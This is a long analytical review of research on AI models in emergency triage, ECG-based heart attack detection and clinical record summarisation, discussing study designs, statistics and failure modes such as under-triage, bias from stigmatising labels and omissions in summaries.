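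The prompt in Ramaswamy's test required a letter from A to D, which real users don't ask for, along with a confidence score. The instructions were to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if the program would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, OpenAI responded to the study by saying that this did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

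In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the 52 percent came from the format. Their two studies of general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave opposite results.

The first study used 17 new scenarios and five models. Accuracy was 63.6 percent with the exam-style prompt and 70.1 percent when the models received an ordinary message from a patient and could answer freely. The researchers then reran their asthma case, changing only the answer format, with 25 runs for each model and format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered in prose. The same change raised the count from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

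Based on this, an earlier version of the paper argued that natural interaction corrects triage errors. But the ordinary messages differed from the exam-style prompts in several ways at once, and the scenarios differed from Ramaswamy's. The patient with ketoacidosis, for instance, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, which made the emergency much harder to overlook.

The second study used Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes and six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a clinician checked the result. They then varied the wording and the answer format separately. Two language models graded the prose answers on the original four-level scale.

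| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam-style instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the six models did worst in prose, the most natural format. They under-triaged emergencies in 50 percent of prose responses, almost the same as Ramaswamy's rate, compared with 8 of 48 responses in the original format. All 8 were to the asthma case without test results.

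Most of this increase seems to come from the grading. The scale has no level for "today" between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders put much of this advice at the 24-to-48-hour level. Every answer they marked too low for an emergency was at that level. When the researchers sent the same message and asked for a single-letter answer, all six models chose the emergency department every time.

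A clinician who reviewed a sample of the prose answers judged 20 of 23 safe. The clinician also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department. If that doubt is justified, 28 of the 33 errors in Ramaswamy's study are open to dispute.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer say that natural conversation corrects triage errors, because their second study suggests the opposite and neither study contained a conversation. About 60 percent of the prose answers made the advice depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37 percent included a question for the patient, but no patient replied. The researchers consider a test with scripted replies the most important experiment still to be done. They also concede that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

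The challenge largely undermines the 52 percent as a general failure rate for AI triage, but it does not show that the models are safe. All six models had trouble with the asthma case without test results, whatever the format. A friend's remark could also do more harm than Ramaswamy's results suggest. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on all 16 versions of the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, using the original exam-style prompt. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

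Tests on other conditions also find fewer errors than Ramaswamy's, though results vary widely between models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models generally recognised cases needing immediate care and misjudged the milder ones more often. Overall accuracy was 89 percent, but half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 percent.

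### The opening complaint and what comes after it

A vignette presents all the facts at once, whereas a triage nurse gets them a few at a time. The patient states a main complaint, and the nurse asks about its history, other symptoms and medicines, and measures vital signs. A patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion may mention the stomach first and an aching arm several questions later. The triage decision then depends on whether the nurse revises the first impression after hearing about the arm.

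Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested this with written conversations between a nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of them from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Six models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level at five points in each conversation. The first point came after four turns, which contained the main complaint.

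The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the share of cases with true level i and predicted level j, and E is the share expected if the predictions were unrelated to the true levels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

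With the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse on the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 and the larger Qwen model scored lower later in the simulated conversations than after the first four turns.

In another test, the models could choose when to commit to an answer, and three expert clinicians did the same task on the same 50 simulated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait longer and did far better.

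| Who made the decision | Complete record, 425 cases | Own choice of moment, 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.009 |
| Three clinicians | not tested | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |

To find out which parts of a conversation mattered, Srirag and colleagues deleted one part at a time. Deleting the first four turns changed the models' scores at that point by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect persisted through the end of the conversation. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, even though they contained useful facts. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list the warning signs in the later turns, they agreed on an average of 3.8 signs in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent.

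They then measured the probability that the Gemma and Qwen models assigned to the correct level as the conversation went on. It typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value, although the added evidence should have raised it. The researchers conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to use it. This goes slightly beyond the data, because they asked only Claude and GPT to list warning signs and did not measure those models' probabilities. But Claude and GPT did not improve with more conversation either, so the conclusion is probably right for them too.

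The gap between the models and the clinicians is harder to interpret. The three clinicians agreed almost perfectly with the recorded level, far above the 59 percent accuracy that the Emergency Severity Index handbook cites for nurses. This suggests that the simulated patients were easier to assess than real ones, which makes the models' low scores look worse but also means that the gap may be a different size in real triage.

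In the main tests, the researchers switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Switching it on helped only the smallest Gemma model, and only slightly. Fraile Navarro's team also found, in a single run, that two Claude models did a little worse on Ramaswamy's vignettes with extended reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

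Every model rated the most urgent cases as less urgent than they were, and the models' answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. This may matter less for heart attacks than it sounds, because level 2 is correct for chest pain that could be acute coronary syndrome. A model that relies on the first complaint should do reasonably well when that complaint is chest pain. The patients at risk are those whose first complaint is breathlessness or an upset stomach. Pope's team found that doctors were also more likely to miss a heart attack when the main complaint was shortness of breath.

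A chatbot that asks a patient sensible questions may still misjudge how urgent the case is. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, who reveals only facts supported by a real hospital record. A separate program then judges the urgency from what the model has found out. In another part of the test, the models receive a finished conversation and assign the urgency level themselves. Models that did well at one task did not consistently do well at the other.

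### Labels in the patient's record

Hospital staff sometimes record the kind of irrelevant facts that Croskerry warned about, such as a history of mental illness, and a language model will read them.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes an experiment on this by Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Using emergency records from two US hospitals, the researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked several models which patient should go first. With neutral records, the models did better than chance at picking the patient who later got worse.

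The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department reversed the model's choice in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and it worsened the choices of every model at both hospitals. A history of psychiatric emergencies reversed the choice in up to 9.5 percent. In all, the team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail, and results varied a lot between models.

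This study has an advantage over the vignette studies because the right answer is what happened to the patient, not a panel's opinion. The researchers described the same idea neutrally, as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatising terms. The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. That difference is a good reply to anyone who defends the models on the grounds that, if people who visit often are less likely to be seriously ill, the label is evidence and a sensible triage nurse would give it some weight too. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also tested stigmatising language on models, notes that clinicians often use it without meaning to.

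The evidence on race and sex is more mixed. Jarrett's team found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data were compatible with ChatGPT Health under-triaging Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than white patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports biases across combinations of sex and race. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026), a short news item, warns that consumer symptom checkers treat men and women differently in a way that could misdirect people with acute coronary syndrome. Younger women had the highest odds of a miss in Pope's study, so this would be the closest match yet between the errors of machines and those of doctors, but it needs better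 evidence than a news item.

Even when models are biased, their bias can be the opposite of hospital staff's. Srirag and colleagues cite work by Omar and colleagues in which models rated marginalised patients as more urgent than other patients with the same symptoms. By contrast, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI triage, cites a matched comparison in which African American patients received less urgent triage levels than white patients and waited longer.

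### Shared causes and mere resemblance

None of these studies gave models the first-visit records of people whom emergency departments sent home during a heart attack, which would have tested directly whether models miss the same patients as doctors. The studies can only show whether models' errors and doctors' errors have similar causes.

Neither a doctor nor a model can separate the sick from the healthy very well using only the patient's account. Adding test results and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent. Hospitals keep their miss rate low with an ECG and repeated troponin tests, but a chatbot talking to someone at home usually has neither. Stigmatising notes also affect both doctors and models, since the model reads what the staff wrote.

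The resemblance is weaker for anchoring. Srirag's team moved the opening complaint to the end of the conversation, and once the models had read it, their scores returned to normal. If the models were simply relying on what came first, the late complaint should have made little difference. They seem to give the complaint most of the weight wherever it appears. Order may play some part, since shuffling the turns did change the scores, but the models clearly aren't affected by tiredness or a crowded waiting room.

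Emergency doctors and ChatGPT Health also seem to make different choices when they are unsure. Doctors keep many people who turn out to be fine. When the physicians in Ramaswamy's study would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73 percent of the time. This tendency may be easier to change in a program than in a profession, but changing a program's instructions can also make it less accurate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to think like an experienced triage clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient must be seen. On the patient-style vignettes, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 74 to 90 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81 to 67 percent.

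A model can also repeat the same error more consistently than a doctor. ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient the same disputed advice in 28 of 32 responses. The answers from Srirag's six models matched one another more than they matched the correct answer, and a majority vote among them did not solve the problem. A patient whom one doctor misjudges may do better with the next doctor on duty, but a second chatbot asked the same question has a good chance of repeating the first one's mistake.

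## The view that AI can catch cases that people miss

The strongest evidence for this view comes from software that reads ECGs. Two chatbots may make the same mistake because they learned from much the same text, but a model that learns from ECGs and from what doctors later found in the patients' arteries has a different source of information. It could pick up signs of a heart attack that doctors never learned to look for, much as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model picked out high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

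### How a model learns what the ST rule leaves out

A ten-second ECG from 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 voltage measurements, but the usual rule for detecting heart attacks needs only a handful of measurements of the ST segment.

To train a model on all of them, developers can collect ECGs from patients who went on to have angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. They label each ECG y = 1 if the examination showed a blocked artery and y = 0 if it didn't. The model converts the tracing into a probability p that an artery is blocked, and the training program calculates a penalty:

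penalty = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the artery was blocked, the penalty is 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the average penalty, then repeats this many times.

The penalty depends only on whether the artery is blocked, so training does not inherently favour ST elevation over any other sign. The T wave is the rounded bump after the ST segment. Early in a blockage, it can grow too large relative to the spike before it, while the ST segment has hardly moved. If such T waves tend to occur with blocked arteries in the training data, the model will learn to give them weight.

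If the developers used doctors' readings as labels instead of angiography results, the model would learn to repeat the doctors' misses. But angiography labels are also incomplete, because patients sent home undiagnosed usually never had an angiogram.

The American College of Cardiology's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.91 for one ECG model, against 0.65 for clinicians reading the ECG and 0.71 for conventional troponin tests. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate group of patients, the model scored 0.85 for heart attacks caused by a ruptured or eroded plaque, close to the 0.87 of a high-sensitivity troponin test. This is impressive because an ECG takes minutes, while troponin takes hours to rise. However,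 the blood test was more sensitive, which matters more when deciding whom to send home.

### Queen of Hearts and 95 physicians

The model with the most published evidence is Queen of Hearts, from the company Powerful Medical. It looks for a blocked coronary artery whether or not the ST segment has risen. Shroyer, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared it with 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists in Texas, in a study that the emergency medicine website REBEL EM reviews. Everyone read the same ECGs and said whether they would call in the team that reopens arteries.

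Queen of Hearts found 89 percent of the blocked arteries, while the emergency physicians found 59 percent and the cardiologists 51 percent. It also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 11 percent of the harmless tracings, compared with 28 percent for the emergency physicians and 20 percent for the cardiologists.

The study used only 18 ECGs, nine of them from patients with blocked arteries, so the 89 percent is eight out of nine, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 99.7 percent. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult ECGs, showing either blocked arteries without the classic ST elevation or harmless conditions that imitate it. Doctors would do better on an ordinary day's ECGs, and the gap between them and the software might shrink.

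Two other details weaken the result. The one blocked artery that Queen of Hearts missed was in a tracing with an electrical fault called left bundle branch block, and REBEL EM notes that the researchers had mischaracterised a tracing of that type. The researchers found that this made little difference overall, but with nine cases, each doubtful label could change the result by 11 percentage points. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA sees promise in new AI model for heart attack detection* reports that the model was trained by Stephen W. Smith, an emergency physician and ECG teacher who co-wrote the study.

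Emergency physicians found more of the blocked arteries and cardiologists raised fewer false alarms, but their overall accuracy was almost identical (65.6 and 65.5 percent). In the picture of two overlapping curves, the means for sick and healthy patients are about 0.8 standard deviations apart for the emergency physicians and 0.9 for the cardiologists. The two groups therefore differ mainly in where they set the threshold. For Queen of Hearts, the distance is about 2.4, which is why it made fewer errors of both kinds.

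### Larger studies, and the patients they leave out

Herman, Mumma and colleagues ran the AI software Queen of Hearts on the first ECGs of 1,032 patients at three heart centres, all of whom had triggered an emergency call to the team that reopens arteries. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), 601 of them proved to have an ST-elevation heart attack or its equivalent. The software detected 553 of these (92 percent) on the first ECG, while standard triage detected 427 (71 percent).

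The college also reports false positive rates of 7.9 percent for the software and 41.8 percent for standard triage, both as shares of all 1,032 patients. Among the 431 patients who were not having such a heart attack, the software's false positive rate was about 19 percent, which matches the specificity of 81 percent in Cardiovascular Business' *AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks*.

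The same article gives standard triage a specificity of 29 percent, so the usual reading flagged 71 percent of the patients who were having these heart attacks and 71 percent of those who weren't. This result, which is no better than chance, probably reflects how patients got into the study. Someone had to suspect a heart attack strongly enough to raise the alarm, so the study left out all the patients whom doctors had correctly recognised as healthy. That makes the usual reading look much worse than it is and exaggerates the software's advantage.

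It also means that none of the 601 was a missed heart attack in the sense used here, because the hospitals found them all, although sometimes only after a later ECG. Mohamad Alkhouli, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, praised the work in an accompanying editorial but asked for studies that follow new patients in more varied groups.

The results for Queen of Hearts vary a great deal between groups of patients. Carvalho, Belzer and colleagues tested it on 224 people who had emergency angiography for a suspected heart attack without ST elevation. Their abstract in Powerful Medical's *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that the software missed 42 percent of the blocked arteries on the first ECG, and 34 percent when it could also read repeat ECGs.

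| What Queen of Hearts read | Blocked arteries found | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hand-picked ECGs | 89% (8 of 9) | 11% |
| First ECGs from 1,032 emergency calls | 92% (553 of 601) | 19% |
| ECGs from another 304 emergency calls | 89% | 27% |
| About 18,000 ECGs from several countries | 81% | 6% |
| First ECGs of 224 high-risk patients without ST elevation | 58% (75 of 129) | 22% |

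The last row excludes everyone with ST elevation, which removes the cases that are easiest for both software and doctors. The remaining patients are closer to the group in which departments miss heart attacks, and the software looks much less impressive with them.

The European Society of Cardiology (2026) describes a more encouraging study of such patients, which Federico Nani of the Central Hospital in Bolzano, Italy, presented in March 2026. The study followed 1,490 people with suspected acute coronary syndrome and no ST elevation on the first ECG. A smartphone tool flagged 108 of them, 91 correctly, and missed 27 blocked arteries. It therefore found 77 percent of the 118 blocked arteries and flagged only about 1 percent of the other patients.

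The society also quotes a negative predictive value of 98 percent, but a tool that cleared all 1,490 patients would have scored 92 percent. The actual tool missed 23 percent of cases.

The society says human ECG reading "correctly identified" blocked arteries in 42 percent of cases, but this figure probably measures something different from the tool's 77 percent. The society uses the same phrase for the tool's 84 percent, which is the share of its alarms that were right (91 of 108). The 42 percent matches the share of angiography patients who had a blocked artery (118 of 283). If that is where the figure comes from, the tool would have spared many people an angiogram, but the study doesn't show that it found blocked arteries the hospital had missed.

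Two smaller results bear more directly on missed cases. In a series of 42 patients with blocked arteries, listed by REBEL EM, Queen of Hearts detected the blockage in 72 percent of the first ECGs that conventional software had labelled normal. Because every patient in the series had a blocked artery, it can't show how often Queen of Hearts raises false alarms. In a study of 53 people with a sudden blockage of the main artery at the front of the heart, the ST criteria missed 20 on the first ECG. Queen of Hearts and expert readers each caught all 20.

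The experts' success suggests that the software has learned a skill that a few people already have. This fits the view that many misses are errors of judgement, since a good enough reader could have seen the evidence. The software could still be very useful, because most departments don't have such an expert on duty overnight.

Earlier detection might also help patients who are diagnosed late. In the European Society of Cardiology's *Can AI improve the detection of occlusion MIs from ECGs*, an ECG model flagged 47 percent of the patients who waited more than two hours between arriving and having an artery reopened. The flagged patients' median troponin level was about three times that of the others, so the model seems to have picked out those with more heart damage.

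### A trial with 6,007 patients

Most of these studies ran the software on old ECGs, so they can't show whether doctors would have acted on its advice. DIFOCCULT-3, a trial in Turkey, gave doctors AI readings. It assigned interventional cardiologists (the specialists who reopen arteries) to one of two approaches, and each patient received the approach of the team on duty. Some teams relied on the usual ST-elevation rules. The others actively looked for blocked arteries, using their own judgement, AI-assisted ECG reading and bedside heart ultrasound.

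*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports on the 4,089 patients without clear ST elevation. Among those who had a blocked artery, the teams looking for one identified 63.7 percent. The guideline's high-risk criteria, which should catch such patients under the usual rules, identified 7.1 percent. Some of the abstract's counts and percentages are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to change the overall result.

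Some of this gain came from a lower threshold. The teams looking for blocked arteries also flagged 20 percent of the patients who didn't have one, compared with 4 percent under the usual criteria. If the bell-curve picture is roughly right, loosening the usual criteria until they produced that many false alarms would have increased the share of blocked arteries caught from 7 percent to about 31 percent. The rest of the improvement, from 31 to 64 percent, presumably came from better information.

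It is unclear how much of that was due to AI, because the teams also had ultrasound and an instruction to look harder. The 7.1 percent is also a low baseline, and it partly reflects how rarely doctors used the high-risk criteria. They recorded only 148 of the 1,894 patients under the usual rules as meeting these criteria, and Aslanger and Aggul observe that hospitals apply them inconsistently.

The trial's main outcome is death and readmission to hospital within a year, according to Powerful Medical's *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI (DIFOCCULT-3)* (2024). The abstract covers only diagnosis. On its product page, Powerful Medical advertises that patients in the AI-assisted group had their arteries reopened faster, which should help them but doesn't show that fewer died. A trial that isolates the software would give stronger evidence of its effect. Syfrah,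 a website that copies trial registry entries, describes one that randomises patients without ST elevation and compares how soon they are treated and how much troponin their hearts release.

### What the US regulator authorised

Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo process, a route for devices that have no approved equivalent. The company calls it the first FDA authorisation for an AI system that checks ECGs for heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist.

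Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* restricts the software to patients aged 22 or over with symptoms of a possible acute coronary syndrome, and intends it for those whose first ECG looked low-risk or indeterminate to staff. A cardiology specialist should review its findings. A negative result doesn't rule out a heart attack, and staff should proceed exactly as they would have without the software.

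Under these rules, the software provides a second reading that can raise an alarm but can't cancel one. If staff follow the rules, it can't cause a miss that would not have happened anyway. How many misses it prevents depends on how often it fails on the same patients as the first reader. In Herman's data, the usual reading missed 174 of the 601 heart attacks on the first ECG, and the software missed 48. Even if all 48 were among the 174, the software would have caught the other 126, or 72 percent of those misses. If the two made their errors independently, it would have caught about 160.

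Catching more cases also means more false alarms, and the number of false alarms per real case rises as blocked arteries get rarer. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 patients with a reassuring first ECG have a blocked artery, and that the software performs as it did on the 18,000 international ECGs. It would find 16 of the 20 and raise about 62 false alarms, or nearly four for each blocked artery it found. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm takes a cardiologist only a few minutes to check. It would be less so if tired staff began to ignore the alarms, or to treat the absence of an alarm as an all-clear.

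Queen of Hearts also checks only for completely blocked arteries. Many heart attacks come from a partial blockage, and doctors would still need the blood test to find those even if the software worked perfectly.

### AI at the triage desk

Other systems estimate how sick a patient is from the information available on arrival. Taylor and colleagues evaluated one that advises triage nurses and was already in use. According to the summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026), nurses with the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The evaluation is valuable because it studied nurses at work, who were free to ignore the advice. It is weaker evidence about heart attacks, since many people having one never need critical care, and a patient can get a prompt ECG despite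 the wrong triage level.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four tested models that predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care, and these models had a combined AUC of 0.874. Four studies compared a model directly with another method, and the model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

A model with an AUC of 0.874 would still raise many false alarms in a busy department. If the scores of critically ill patients and everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC puts the two means about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A hospital that wanted to miss only 3 percent of critically ill patients would then have to flag 60 percent of everyone else. Conventional triage with an AUC 0.1 lower would have to flag 79 percent, so the model would be a real improvement. However, Ashour and El-Banna caution that a good AUC doesn't establish that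 a model is better at the thresholds hospitals use.

They also project that such a gain from AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms for every 10,000 emergency visits. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four false alarms for each extra case caught. In the worst combination, 120 false alarms and 12 cases, there would be ten. The trade-off was less favourable for McCarthy's doctors, who made about 15 needless admissions for each heart attack caught.

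But these are projections. Ashour and El-Banna calculated the figure of 12 to 38 patients from assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set the threshold, and nobody has counted actual cases. The studies behind the models also share weaknesses, including too few tests at hospitals other than the one that supplied the data.

### No severe errors among 26 emergencies

There is less evidence for language models. The dispute over ChatGPT Health concerned a few invented emergencies, whereas *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used 300 real messages patients had sent to a medical website. The models sorted the messages into four levels: self-care, a routine appointment, review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Two researchers had agreed on the correct level for each message and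 classed 26 as emergencies.

Zhou and Li counted an error as severe if the model's answer was at least two levels too low. The four leading language models made no severe errors among the 26 emergencies. Two older kinds of text classifier, trained on 364 and 700 labelled messages, made seven and eight respectively. The language models were therefore safer than the cheaper classifiers, even though they were small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that newer systems have since overtaken.

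The models still underrated many emergencies by one level. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for nine of the 26, GPT-4o-mini for 10, Qwen3-8B for 11 and Llama 3.1-8B for 15. These patients would have waited up to two days for a doctor. ChatGPT Health made the same error in 33 of 64 answers in Ramaswamy's test, and none of those would count as severe under-triage by Zhou and Li's definition either.

The zero itself is less reassuring than it looks. If a model makes severe errors in a share p of emergencies, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

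(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

For 26 emergencies, 3/n is 11.5 percent, and solving the equation exactly gives 10.9 percent. A model that badly underrated one emergency in ten would have about a one in 15 chance of making no such errors on this test. To lower the limit to 3 percent, the figure often quoted for emergency departments, a model would need to make no such errors in about 100 emergencies. Lowering it to 0.5 percent would require 600. Combining the four models' results doesn't help much, because they all read the same 26 messages.

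Zhou and Li's confidence interval of 0 to 0 percent for the severe error rate is an artefact of their method. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their cases, and since none of those cases had a severe error, none of the resamples could have one either. They acknowledge this problem and warn that finding no severe errors in so small a sample does not guarantee safety in use.

The way Zhou and Li chose the messages probably made the test easier too. Emergencies are rare on such websites, so they searched for alarming keywords in the patients' messages and for urgent advice in the doctors' replies. That favours people who describe their emergency in recognisable terms. They then judged each message from its text alone, without knowing what the patient turned out to have. If someone whose heart attack felt like indigestion had written in about an upset stomach, they could have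 labelled the message as self-care, and a model that gave the same answer would have been marked correct.

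## What AI summaries leave out

An AI system can help with a faint warning sign only if the sign reaches whoever makes the decision. ECG software reads the tracing itself, but in other hospital tools, a language model reads a long patient record and the doctor reads its summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names tools of this kind at Stanford and Penn Medicine, and another that the company Epic builds into its records software. Summaries that keep the faint signs could help a hurried doctor catch a patient who would otherwise go home. If the summaries omit those signs, the doctor gets an account that is easier to read but just as misleading.

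### Summarising as triage

Like a triage nurse ranking patients by apparent urgency, a summariser ranks facts by apparent importance, and it has to leave most of them out. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested summaries of hospital stays. The records averaged 359 sentences and the summaries about 36.

Lin and colleagues write this ranking down explicitly. For each sentence s in a record S, they define

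salience(s) = P(a clinician would include the content of s in a summary, given S)

and they count an omission when a sentence with high salience has no counterpart in the AI summary. They trained a model to estimate salience using 5,000 hospital stays that doctors had summarised by hand.

Salience in this sense measures what doctors usually write down, which may differ from what would have changed a decision. A sentence that looks trivial on its own can be decisive next to another, but the model's AUC rose only from 0.825 when it scored each sentence separately to 0.828 when it could also use the rest of the record.

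Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found a similar ranking of whole documents. For each of 99 emergency patients, GPT-4o chose which notes from the patient's last hospital stay to read, then wrote a one-sentence history. It chose the old ECG report for all 12 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, and for none of the 23 with abdominal pain. Leaving it out is sensible for most stomach aches, but a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion could easily be in the second group, and doctors use an old ECG to tell whether a change on today's tracing is new.

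### A constructed example

The following note is a made-up example, not a real case.

1. Man, 56. Burning pain in upper abdomen and chest since about 10 pm yesterday.
2. Started after a large curry. Has had similar episodes before.
3. Known acid reflux. Ran out of omeprazole last week.
4. No known heart disease or diabetes. Never smoked.
5. Pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level normal.
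6. Mild tenderness in upper abdomen.
7. ECG at 8:10 am normal.
8. Wife says last night's pain had gone by midnight and this pain started at 7:30 am.
9. Blood taken at 8:20 am. Troponin very low.
10. Some relief from antacid. Keen to go home.

A language model might plausibly summarise it like this:

> 56-year-old man with known acid reflux, out of omeprazole for a week, with burning upper abdominal and chest pain since last night after a large meal. No cardiac history. Vital signs and ECG normal, troponin very low. Partial relief from antacid.

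The note supports every statement in the summary, but the summary omits line 8, which records that the current pain began only 50 minutes before the blood test. A doctor who reads only the summary will think the pain began about ten hours before the test, well past the three hours needed for one very low troponin to rule out a heart attack. The summary therefore supports sending the man home. At 50 minutes, it is too early for troponin to rule out a heart attack, so the full note supports keeping him for a second blood test and another ECG.

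He may well have reflux, and a doctor who read line 8 might still overlook its meaning, as the models in Srirag's triage study listed warning signs without using them. But if the summary omits the line, the doctor can't use it at all. A summariser could easily rank it low, because it comes from a relative, it seems to repeat line 1, and most of the other lines fit reflux. It becomes important only when someone compares its time with the time in line 9.

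### Omission, softening and invention

A summary can also soften a fact or invent one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "moderate" when the cardiology note had called it "severe". Removing doubt can also make a problem sound less serious, as when a doctor's "probably reflux" becomes "reflux". Researchers usually count softening as an inaccuracy or a "hallucination" (an invented fact), so it is hard to know how common it is.

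*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation from a recording or transcript. Two of the three produced notes of telephone calls describing physical examinations that had not taken place. A note that falsely records a normal examination can hide a danger as effectively as one that leaves out a symptom.

A suspicious reader can check an invented statement by looking for it in the record. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and see whether each one is in the summary, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In the constructed example, nothing in the summary would prompt the reader to check again when the pain began.

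Software that checks summaries also has trouble noticing omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox's team made flawed copies of clinical notes, removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. They tested whether a checking model, which could read the transcript of the consultation, scored each flawed copy below the original. Eight versions of the checker did so in 79 to 94 percent of cases when a fact had been added or changed, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one was missing (guessing would succeed in 50 percent). Without the original note for comparison, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect notes.

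The weakness extends beyond medicine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test by Fu and colleagues that gives models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models scored between 86.2 and 99.5 percent at finding insertions, on a measure that penalises both missed edits and false reports. Their scores were 56.9 percent lower on average for deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model processes text by giving more or less weight to each piece of it, and a deleted passage leaves nothing to weigh. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped, but someone checking a real summary doesn't know where the gaps are. The results are a reason to doubt that one model could reliably check another's summary of security alerts or incident reports for omissions, but they don't show how often such a summary would leave out an important alert.

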